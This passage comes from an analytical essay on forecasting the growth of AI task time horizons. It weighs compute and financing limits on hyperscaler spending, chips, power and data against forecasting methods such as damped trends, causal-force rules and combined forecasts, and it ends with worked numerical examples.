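They then fitted lines with a shared slope to 30 data points on logarithmic scales. The R² was 0.906, where 1 would mean perfectly straight lines with identical slopes. The points flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained its models of every size on the same amount of text, so the ratio of text to model size varied. Replacing each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have trained a model to predict text equally well raised the R² to 0.949.

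This is better evidence than a trend over time because somebody changed the compute and kept the methods the same, which is roughly the intervention Woodward's test requires. But the 30 points come from only two families, and they test only the first step. They don't show that compute for experiments determines how fast methods improve, an assumption that accounts for about half of the predicted slowdown.

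The historical record can't be used to test that assumption either, because it has the same problem as the cost data that fit both Wright's law and Moore's law. OpenAI's compute and time horizons rose steadily at nearly the same rate, but its staff also grew steadily, by about 1.6 times a year. A model in which researchers' ideas drive all progress in methods could fit the same history and predict that slower compute growth would reduce progress much less.

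### Four years' delay, or seven

Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, as reported by The Information. They assumed that spending would then keep growing at its 2029–30 rate and that compute per dollar would keep growing at its past rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at nearly its old pace until about 2028 and then slows.

With slower compute growth, AI would reach one-month tasks at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay would be seven years. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, so it needs two or more extra doublings after the slowdown starts, and each of those takes more than a year longer than it would have on the old trend.

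The slight flattening in the results of two model families, Llama and Qwen, greatly affects the projected delay but is weak support for a longer one. A curve that allows for diminishing returns raises the R² only from 0.949 to 0.972, yet it increases the delay for one-week tasks at 50% success from two years to seven.

### Labour, and the faster line of 2026

The researchers checked what happens if human labour also contributes to better methods. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They included only human labour, however. With the same weights, and compute growth falling from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow nearly sevenfold every year to keep the horizon on its earlier trend. Cotra estimates that AI has raised labour at Anthropic about tenfold, and an increase of that size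 would be enough for a little over one year. After three years, labour would have to be 300 times its starting level.

The main model also rules out a software-driven acceleration, in which AI improves AI methods faster and faster without extra hardware. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their forecast to the period before any such acceleration. Researchers disagree about whether limited compute would prevent one. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that there is a good chance it wouldn't, but describes itself as a rough research note.

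Becker no longer fully agrees with the paper. He accepts that some progress in methods may not depend on compute, and that AI labour might outweigh a compute slowdown. He is now inclined to think that AI will reach remarkable milestones before a slowdown matters. The 2026 data support his view. METR's measured horizon was roughly 40 hours in November, about two doublings short of a 167-hour working month. AI would reach that length in mid-2027 at 3.6 months per doubling, and in early 2028 even at seven months per doubling, around when compute growth slows in OpenAI's plans.

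The same data are also evidence against the model. If horizons and compute grow at nearly the same rate, compute must grow about tenfold a year for horizons to grow tenfold. But Epoch AI found in November that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Since chips deliver about 30% more computation per dollar each year, compute itself was growing only four- or fivefold. Something besides compute must have contributed, or METR's new tasks make the speed-up look larger than it is.

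A compute slowdown could still slow progress, even if improving methods also drive it. Suppose the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and training compute growth drops from fourfold to twofold a year. If methods keep improving at the same pace, an ε of 0.454 gives a new doubling time of about 4.2 months. If methods slow down in proportion, it is 7.2 months. Most of the disagreement about how much a slowdown would matter is therefore about whether methods would slow along with compute, which nobody has tested.

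### How long the money can grow

Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows capital spending by hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres. The figures from 2027 onwards are analysts' consensus forecasts.

| Year | Capital spending ($ billion) | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 154 | −3% |
| 2024 | 241 | +56% |
| 2025 | 416 | +73% |
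| 2026 | 777 | +87% |
| 2027 | about 1,100 | +42% |
| 2028 | about 1,200 | +9% |
| 2029 | about 1,100 | −8% |
| 2030 | about 1,200 | +9% |

The forecasts in the table resemble the IEA's old solar projections, which showed steep growth to date followed by a plateau. Analysts' forecasts for 2026 were also far too low. Their consensus for that year's AI spending rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July (The Next Web, 2026). The plateau is therefore poor evidence that spending will level off.

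Cash flow is a better reason to expect slower growth. Epoch AI calculated in June that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing by about 70% a year, while their cash from operations was growing by 23%. It projected that spending would overtake cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026 if both trends continued. At the end of October, *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that this had happened, so extending two simple trend lines had correctly predicted when the companies would reach a financial limit.

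A company can keep building past that limit by borrowing or selling shares. The companies have done both, according to *AI“资本局”* (Dong, 2026), a Chinese account of a Morgan Stanley report. Their share of investment-grade bond issues by non-financial companies rose from 2% in 2025 to 19% in 2026. Alphabet stopped buying back its own shares, which had cost it over $60 billion a year, and issued $50 billion of new ones. Morgan Stanley expects the companies' capital spending to exceed $1.2 trillion in 2027, against about $1 trillion of cash from operations.

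If outside funding stopped, the companies would first have to cut spending to close that gap, and could then increase it by only about 23% a year. With chips improving by 30% a year, compute would grow 1.6-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold, which is about 60% of the old rate on a logarithmic scale. In the proportional model, a 3.6-month doubling time would lengthen to about six months, so even a fairly severe financing limit would slow AI progress without stopping it.

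Lenders were still willing to finance AI compute in the summer. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identified nearly $50 billion of debt for data centres and chips that Anthropic will use. Anthropic had announced the project when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. The chip supplier Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest, while a riskier $4.5 billion without Broadcom's promise pays 8.5%. The analysis concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. The debt is good evidence about one successful borrower, which had help from suppliers that profit when it builds.

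Investors became much more nervous in the autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq index fell 5.5%, leaving it 11.9% below its October peak. AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) attributes the fall to the rising cost of borrowing and to the Democrats' midterm victories, which made pauses in data-centre construction more likely. The cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which borrows heavily to rent out AI chips, reached a record, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

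Chip shares fell by more than 10% in both October and November, the first such pair of months since 2008, according to Ehsan (*Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026). Even after those falls, the main chip index was 35.9% higher on 2 December than at the start of the year (EconoTimes, *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop*, 2026). Chip shares fell another 6.4% on 4 December (Ehsan, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*, 2026).

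Share prices reflect what investors expect and can fall a long way before anybody cancels an order for chips. The analyst Dan Ives, who is usually optimistic about technology companies, now expects growth in capital spending to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029. He still expects more than $1 trillion of spending in 2027, according to Oreskovic (2026) in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*. Much of next year's compute is already funded, so a financing squeeze would probably affect compute mainly from 2028 onwards.

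### Chips, power and data

Leading laboratories have so far grown their compute faster than the world's supply of AI chips by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

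If the three laboratories' compute quadruples each year while the world's grows 2.5-fold, their share would rise from 25% to 40%, then 64%, and reach 100% around 2028. The laboratories can't get every chip, so their growth would have to slow before then unless chip production sped up. Epoch AI thinks this speedup would require dramatic economic changes, because AI capital spending is already near $1 trillion a year.

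The date when training data could become a limit can also be estimated, but only very roughly. Epoch AI estimated that text, images, audio and video would provide the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (pieces of text) by 2030, enough for training runs of between 6 × 10^28 and 2 × 10^32 calculations. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26, and training compute has been growing about fivefold a year. At that pace, runs would reach the lower limit in 2028 and the upper one in 2033. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* puts growth in the computing power of the largest training systems at only 3.55-fold a year, which would move the range to between 2029 and 2035. Data generated by AI models could delay these dates further.

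Laboratories have also increased training compute by running their chips for longer, but a run that takes too long would produce a model that is out of date on release. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* calculates that even if laboratories accepted three-year runs, they would reach that limit in about 2031, with an 80% interval from 2028 to 2039.

AI's demand for electricity is growing rapidly, but the figures don't show when supply will run out. AI already uses tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state. The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Its computing capacity has doubled every seven months, according to a separate Epoch AI analysis, so computing per watt has grown by roughly 40% a year.

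The more immediate problem is permission to build. The bank UBS estimates, according to Reuters, that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the data-centre capacity that the United States expects to add in 2028. When additions grow 2.5-fold a year, losing 30% of them once would set the trend back by only about five months. Pauses would do more damage if they spread each year, or if companies couldn't build elsewhere. Meta's president said in November that every hyperscaler is considering building outside the United States.

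Some claims about limits give no checkable date. The Information describes capital, not compute, as the primary bottleneck for AI construction. It cites a cost of up to $50 billion per gigawatt and a projected demand of 156 gigawatts by 2030, which together imply investment of around $7 trillion. These figures show that the build-out would be expensive, but not how much investors will pay or when they will stop. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) supports the opposite view, that compute is scarcer than capital. It estimates that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply it is growing only three- or fourfold.

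### Limits that came late

People have expected compute growth to slow before. In 2022 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that further AI progress would have to rely less on increasing compute. It expected better hardware and methods to make up for only part of the slowdown. ChatGPT came out at the end of that year, and the growth of AI computing capacity surged in 2023.

Some researchers thought the data already showed a slowdown. A 2022 analysis by Epoch AI found slower growth for the largest models since 2016, and another analysis in 2023 found slowing after about 2017. Epoch AI later changed its definition of a frontier model and found a noticeably faster trend, so the apparent slowdown depended partly on which models researchers counted.

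In September 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave a much more specific reason to expect a slowdown, which is that larger projects take longer to build. A laboratory can rent chips almost at once, but a data centre takes one to two years to build and a new chip factory four to five. They estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Investors would want to see results before paying for the next step, so longer lead times would slow growth. OpenAI's compute was then growing about 2.2-fold a year, which would give it a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but they expected longer lead times to delay the cluster until around 2035.

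Fourteen months later, OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year. Edelman and Ho may still be right about the 2030s, since chip factories take years to build. But they also expected a slowdown soon, and spending has sped up instead. Investors didn't wait to see whether each step succeeded, and suppliers such as Broadcom took on part of the risk.

Like the early predictions about lithography, these forecasts identified real limits but underestimated how much people would pay to postpone them. But more money can't keep postponing them for long at the current rate. Spending on AI data centres and their equipment reached 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026. If that share grew by 70% a year, it would be about 20% five years later.

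## Weighting a trend line against knowledge of its limits

At the end of 2026, forecasters have a trend line for AI ability that has been straight or steepening for seven years, but they also have good reasons to expect computing power to grow more slowly from about 2028. Researchers have tested several compromises between extending a trend unchanged and discarding it, mostly on business and economic data.

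### Trends that run against their causes

Armstrong and Collopy (1993), in *Causal Forces*, tested whether very crude causal knowledge improves extrapolation. For each series of past figures, they asked only which way its causes were pushing it. Growth forces push a series up whatever its recent trend, and decay forces push it down. Supporting forces reinforce the current trend, opposing forces resist it, and regressing forces pull the series towards an average. A company's stock levels have opposing forces, for example, because high stocks are expensive to hold and low stocks lead to poor service.

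They called a series "contrary" if its trend ran against its causal force, as when sales fall although the market is growing and the company is promoting the product. They hid the last six years of 126 yearly series and compared two forecasts for those years. One extended the recent trend with Holt's exponential smoothing, a standard method. The other assumed no change from the latest value. The table compares their errors over the six years.

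| Direction of the causes | Number of series | Error from extending the trend ÷ error from assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the trend | 84 | 0.52 |
| Unknown | 22 | 0.67 |
| Against the trend | 20 | 1.10 |

For the 20 contrary series, dropping the trend reduced the median percentage error by 18% one year ahead and by 40% six years ahead. In four other data sets, the reductions were 17% at short range and 43% at long range.

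These figures are less solid than they look. On a measure that compares the two errors series by series, extending the trend was 10% better six years ahead, even for the contrary series. Of the 943 short-range forecasts in the further data, 688 were for numbers of US Navy personnel, all of which Armstrong and Collopy classed as contrary without detailed knowledge of their causes. Another 121 were for Chinese epidemics, which they classed as contrary once growth slowed. Only the remaining 134 depended on judging the causes of each series, though dropping contrary trends helped with those too.

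The middle row of the table matters most for unexplained trend lines. When the researchers couldn't tell whether the causes supported or opposed the trend, extending it still gave an error about a third smaller than assuming no change. Extending the trend helped more when they knew the causes supported it, but that knowledge wasn't necessary.

A slowdown in computing power wouldn't make METR's line contrary. If computing power doubled each year instead of quadrupling, it would still push ability up, and hardly anyone expects time horizons to shrink. The rule uses only the direction of the causes, so forecasters can't use it to decide how much to reduce a trend when its causes still push in the same direction.

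One way to include knowledge of a trend's limits is to split the series into parts and forecast each separately. *Rule-Based Forecasting* (Armstrong, Adya and Collopy, 2001) uses the example of deaths on British roads, which equal the distance driven, which was rising, multiplied by deaths per kilometre, which were falling. Splitting reduced errors by 16% in 150 forecasts where a prior test had favoured it, but increased them by 42% in 75 forecasts where the test hadn't. It is risky because errors in the parts multiply. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. Cotra's biological anchors model split AI progress in this way, and its estimates for two of the parts were too low. For AI, splitting is probably worth the risk only when a forecaster knows that one part is about to change.

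### Damped trends

A forecaster who doesn't know when or why a trend will weaken can shrink it gradually. If S is the latest level and T the latest growth per period, the damped forecast for m periods ahead is:

S + (φ + φ² + … + φ^m) × T

Each step is the previous one multiplied by φ, a number between 0 and 1. With φ at 0.9, growth falls to 90% of its latest rate, then 81%, then 73%. All the future steps add up to φ/(1 − φ) times the latest period's growth, or nine times in this case.

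*Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* (Gardner, 2015) gives another interpretation of the same fraction. If trends run steadily and then suddenly change slope, φ/(1 − φ) is the average number of periods before the change. A damped forecast is therefore the average forecast over all possible stopping dates, assuming that growth has a 1 − φ chance of stopping in each period.

Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, tested damping on 1,001 series from Spyros Makridakis's first large forecasting competition. The average error was 16.2% with damping and 18.1% without. The errors differed little one period ahead, but at 18 periods they were 21.7% with damping and 24.8% without. Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015), in *Golden rule of forecasting*, found an average improvement of 12% across eight papers on damping.

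Most of this evidence comes from trends that add a fixed amount each period, whereas a straight line on a logarithmic plot represents growth by a fixed factor. The textbook page OTexts' *A taxonomy of exponential smoothing methods* leaves out methods that extend exponential growth because they "tend to produce poor forecasts". *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019) lists damping first among its principles. One of its simple methods takes logarithms of nearly every series and extends each at half its average past growth. For a quantity that has been doubling every 3.6 months, this method would forecast 10-fold growth in two years instead of 100-fold.

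Forecasting slower growth than the trend line shows is a sensible default, because unusually fast measured growth is partly luck. Kahneman and Tversky's editor should lower a high sales forecast for the same reason. Trends also end, often at a time the forecaster can't predict. The M4 organisers removed the names of their 100,000 series, so competitors couldn't use knowledge of causes. The competitions therefore tested forecasting without that knowledge, the situation in which Scott Alexander recommends the Lindy rule.

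But damping by default fails on strong, steady trends. In a smaller sample from the first competition, most of the yearly series had strong trends, and damping hardly changed their average error. A commercial system that damped every series produced long-range forecasts far below the strong trends, and Gardner and McKenzie called it "overly conservative". The United Nations has made a similar mistake with birth rates. Astral Codex Ten shows the UN repeatedly projecting that falling rates would level off, while the actual rates kept falling.

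The technology costs that Farmer and Lafond forecast are a closer comparison for AI than most of the series in these competitions. Their undamped forecasts showed no statistically significant bias up to 11 years ahead, so heavy damping would probably have made the forecasts worse.

Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a Golden Rule?*, reanalysed 998 monthly series and found that damping trends did best overall. They still recommend, reasonably, choosing a method based on the features of the series instead of always being cautious. Armstrong and colleagues would also exempt trends with strong, lasting causes from damping. Their example was Moore's law, which they described as a regular doubling of computer performance, although clock speeds had stopped rising a decade earlier.

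Causal knowledge may make long-range forecasts more accurate than damping alone does. *Rule-Based Forecasting vs. Damped-Trend Exponential Smoothing* (Gardner, 1999) compared damping with a system of 99 rules, 23 of which used causal forces. On 90 series, the two did about equally well one year ahead. Six years ahead, the typical error was 14.8% with damping and 11.9% with the rules, though damping did better in one of the three groups of series. Some of the overall gain may have come from the 76 rules that didn't use causal forces.

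### Combining forecasts without counting evidence twice

Luke Muehlhauser, who co-wrote the study of computing trends cited in the section on Moore's law, proposed combining several outside views and then adjusting the result with an inside view. He also wants people to stop saying "the outside view", since there are always several. To guess whether you'll enjoy a restaurant, you might combine its online reviews, a friend's opinion and how much you usually like that kind of food. But if you have just eaten a fruit that makes sour things taste sweet for an hour, you'd be justified in lowering your estimate for tonight's dinner, because you know what the fruit does and how long it lasts.

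Combining has a good record. According to *The M4 Competition*, 12 of its 17 most accurate methods were combinations. The benefit comes from errors that partly cancel. If two forecasts have equally large errors with a correlation of r, averaging them multiplies the typical error by:

√((1 + r)/2)

Averaging two forecasts with equal error variance reduces the standard deviation of the error by 29% if their errors are unrelated, but by less than 3% if the errors have a correlation of 0.9. Whitfill and colleagues fitted their compute model to METR's original trend, so averaging the two adds little independent evidence about past growth. The compute model adds information only about what happens if compute growth changes.

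A forecaster can also count one risk twice. Many past trends weakened because something driving them ran out, and damping already allows for that. Someone who damps METR's line and then lowers the forecast again for a compute slowdown is partly counting the same risk again. Double counting can also make a forecast too high. If AI is already speeding up AI research, the 3.6-month doubling time includes that help, and only *further* acceleration should raise the forecast.

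### A worked example

Suppose the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Over 24 months, the trend line gives 24/3.6 = 6.67 doublings, or about 100-fold growth. If a limit halves the growth rate after month 12, later doublings take 7.2 months, and the total falls to 12/3.6 + 12/7.2 = 5 doublings, or 32-fold growth.

A forecaster who gives equal weight to the forecasts with and without the limit, and averages their doublings, gets 5.83 doublings over two years, or about 57-fold growth. The forecast for month 6 stays at 3.2-fold, because the limit hasn't affected growth by then. A damped forecast with φ at 0.99 a month reaches nearly the same two-year figure, about 60-fold, but its growth slows from the first month. Someone who knows roughly when a limit will arrive shouldn't lower the forecast for the months before it.

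More generally, if p is the probability that growth halves after month L:

doublings in 24 months = 24/3.6 − p × (24 − L)/7.2

| Growth halves after | 25% likely | 50% likely | 75% likely | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| month 6 | 66-fold | 43-fold | 28-fold | 18-fold |
| month 12 | 76-fold | 57-fold | 43-fold | 32-fold |
| month 18 | 88-fold | 76-fold | 66-fold | 57-fold |

Getting the slope right matters at least as much as these adjustments. A 10% longer doubling time would cut the plain line's forecast from about 100-fold to 67-fold, and that 10% is slightly more than any change in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. With METR's original seven-month doubling time, the forecast is 11-fold.

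Growth could also speed up. If it doubles after month 12, the total is 10 doublings, or about 1,000-fold. Suppose a forecaster gives this a 25% chance, the limit 50% and the unchanged line 25%:

0.25 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.25 × 6.67 = 6.67 doublings

This is the same as the plain line's forecast, even though the forecaster thinks the limit is twice as likely as the speed-up. Doubling the growth rate adds twice as many doublings as halving it removes. The forecaster should publish all three outcomes, because "100-fold" alone leaves out the range from 32-fold to 1,000-fold.

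Any precise weight on the recent acceleration is hard to justify. METR cited no decisive evidence that AI caused the acceleration, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Gardner quotes Steven Schnaars, who reviewed 30 years of business forecasts, as warning that those based on accelerating growth had produced the largest errors.

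Some upward branches can't go into an average. In AI 2027, doubling times start at 3.6 months and keep shrinking, which would make the horizon infinite after 36 months. Giving that curve even a 1% weight would make the average infinite too. Castle and colleagues advise averaging only "non-poisonous" methods, and this curve is an extreme example of a poisonous one. Using a median instead of a mean avoids the infinite result.

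### Which facts about a limit matter most

Forecasters should usually consider first when a limit will take effect, because a limit that arrives after the forecast period doesn't matter to the forecast, however severe it is. For example, a financing squeeze that cuts compute only from 2028 shouldn't change a forecast for 2027.

The size of the effect depends on how the driver relates to the outcome. If compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year, the doubling time becomes about 7.2 months by the earlier estimates if progress in methods slows in proportion, and 4.2 months if it doesn't slow at all. In the worked example, if the change is certain to come after month 12, growth is 32-fold in the first case and 73-fold in the second. Learning more about how methods depend on compute could therefore be more useful than another year of points on METR's line.

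Forecasters should also ask whether anything can replace the factor driving a trend. In chips, nothing could replace lower voltages. In AI, borrowing can partly replace cash, and generated data can partly replace human text, but electricity is harder to replace.

The record of similar past limits can give a starting probability that a limit will hold. Of six limits on chips that engineers identified between 1972 and 2001, two largely held: the minimum length of a transistor's channel and the lowest practical voltage. That suggests starting nearer one third than 90%, then adjusting for substitutes. This figure is rough because famous failed predictions are easier to find than successful ones, and financial limits may behave differently from physical ones.

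Even with this information, it may be hard to tell when a limit has begun to matter. Gardner makes this objection to the rule about contrary series, which assumes that forecasters can predict a change in causes or detect it as it happens.

### Who has to prove what

Alexander puts the burden of proof on people who expect the trend to stop. He asks whether they have calculated the growth of data centres and the speed of algorithmic progress, and whether they can say where existing models went wrong. His best argument is that many confident forecasts of flattening came too early. Armstrong and colleagues similarly want evidence from anyone who says things are different now.

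Runchey, in *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, replies that people who extend trends should say in advance what would prove them wrong. He complains that METR specifies a curve and a doubling time, but no result that would make it abandon the curve. He prefers a model that the physicist Didier Sornette developed for financial bubbles, which predicts when a change will come and is refuted if the date passes without one. But that model has seven parameters, and Runchey concedes that METR's record is too short to fit them.

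It is reasonable to ask for reasons both from people who extend a trend line and from people who expect it to bend, but which demand matters more depends on the length of the forecast. Over the next year, someone who expects METR's trend line to bend should have to name a driver that will change in time. Over ten years, the person extending the line has more to explain, because the supply of money, chips and electricity would have to keep growing far beyond anything yet seen.

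People who trust the line can meet Runchey's demand without a complicated model. Starting from a horizon of about 40 hours in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months gives roughly 400 hours a year later, while growing at half that rate gives about 125. They could agree now that a best result below 225 hours by then would count against them. They would also need to agree on what to do if nobody can measure horizons that long, since Kinniment and colleagues are already finding these abilities harder to measure.
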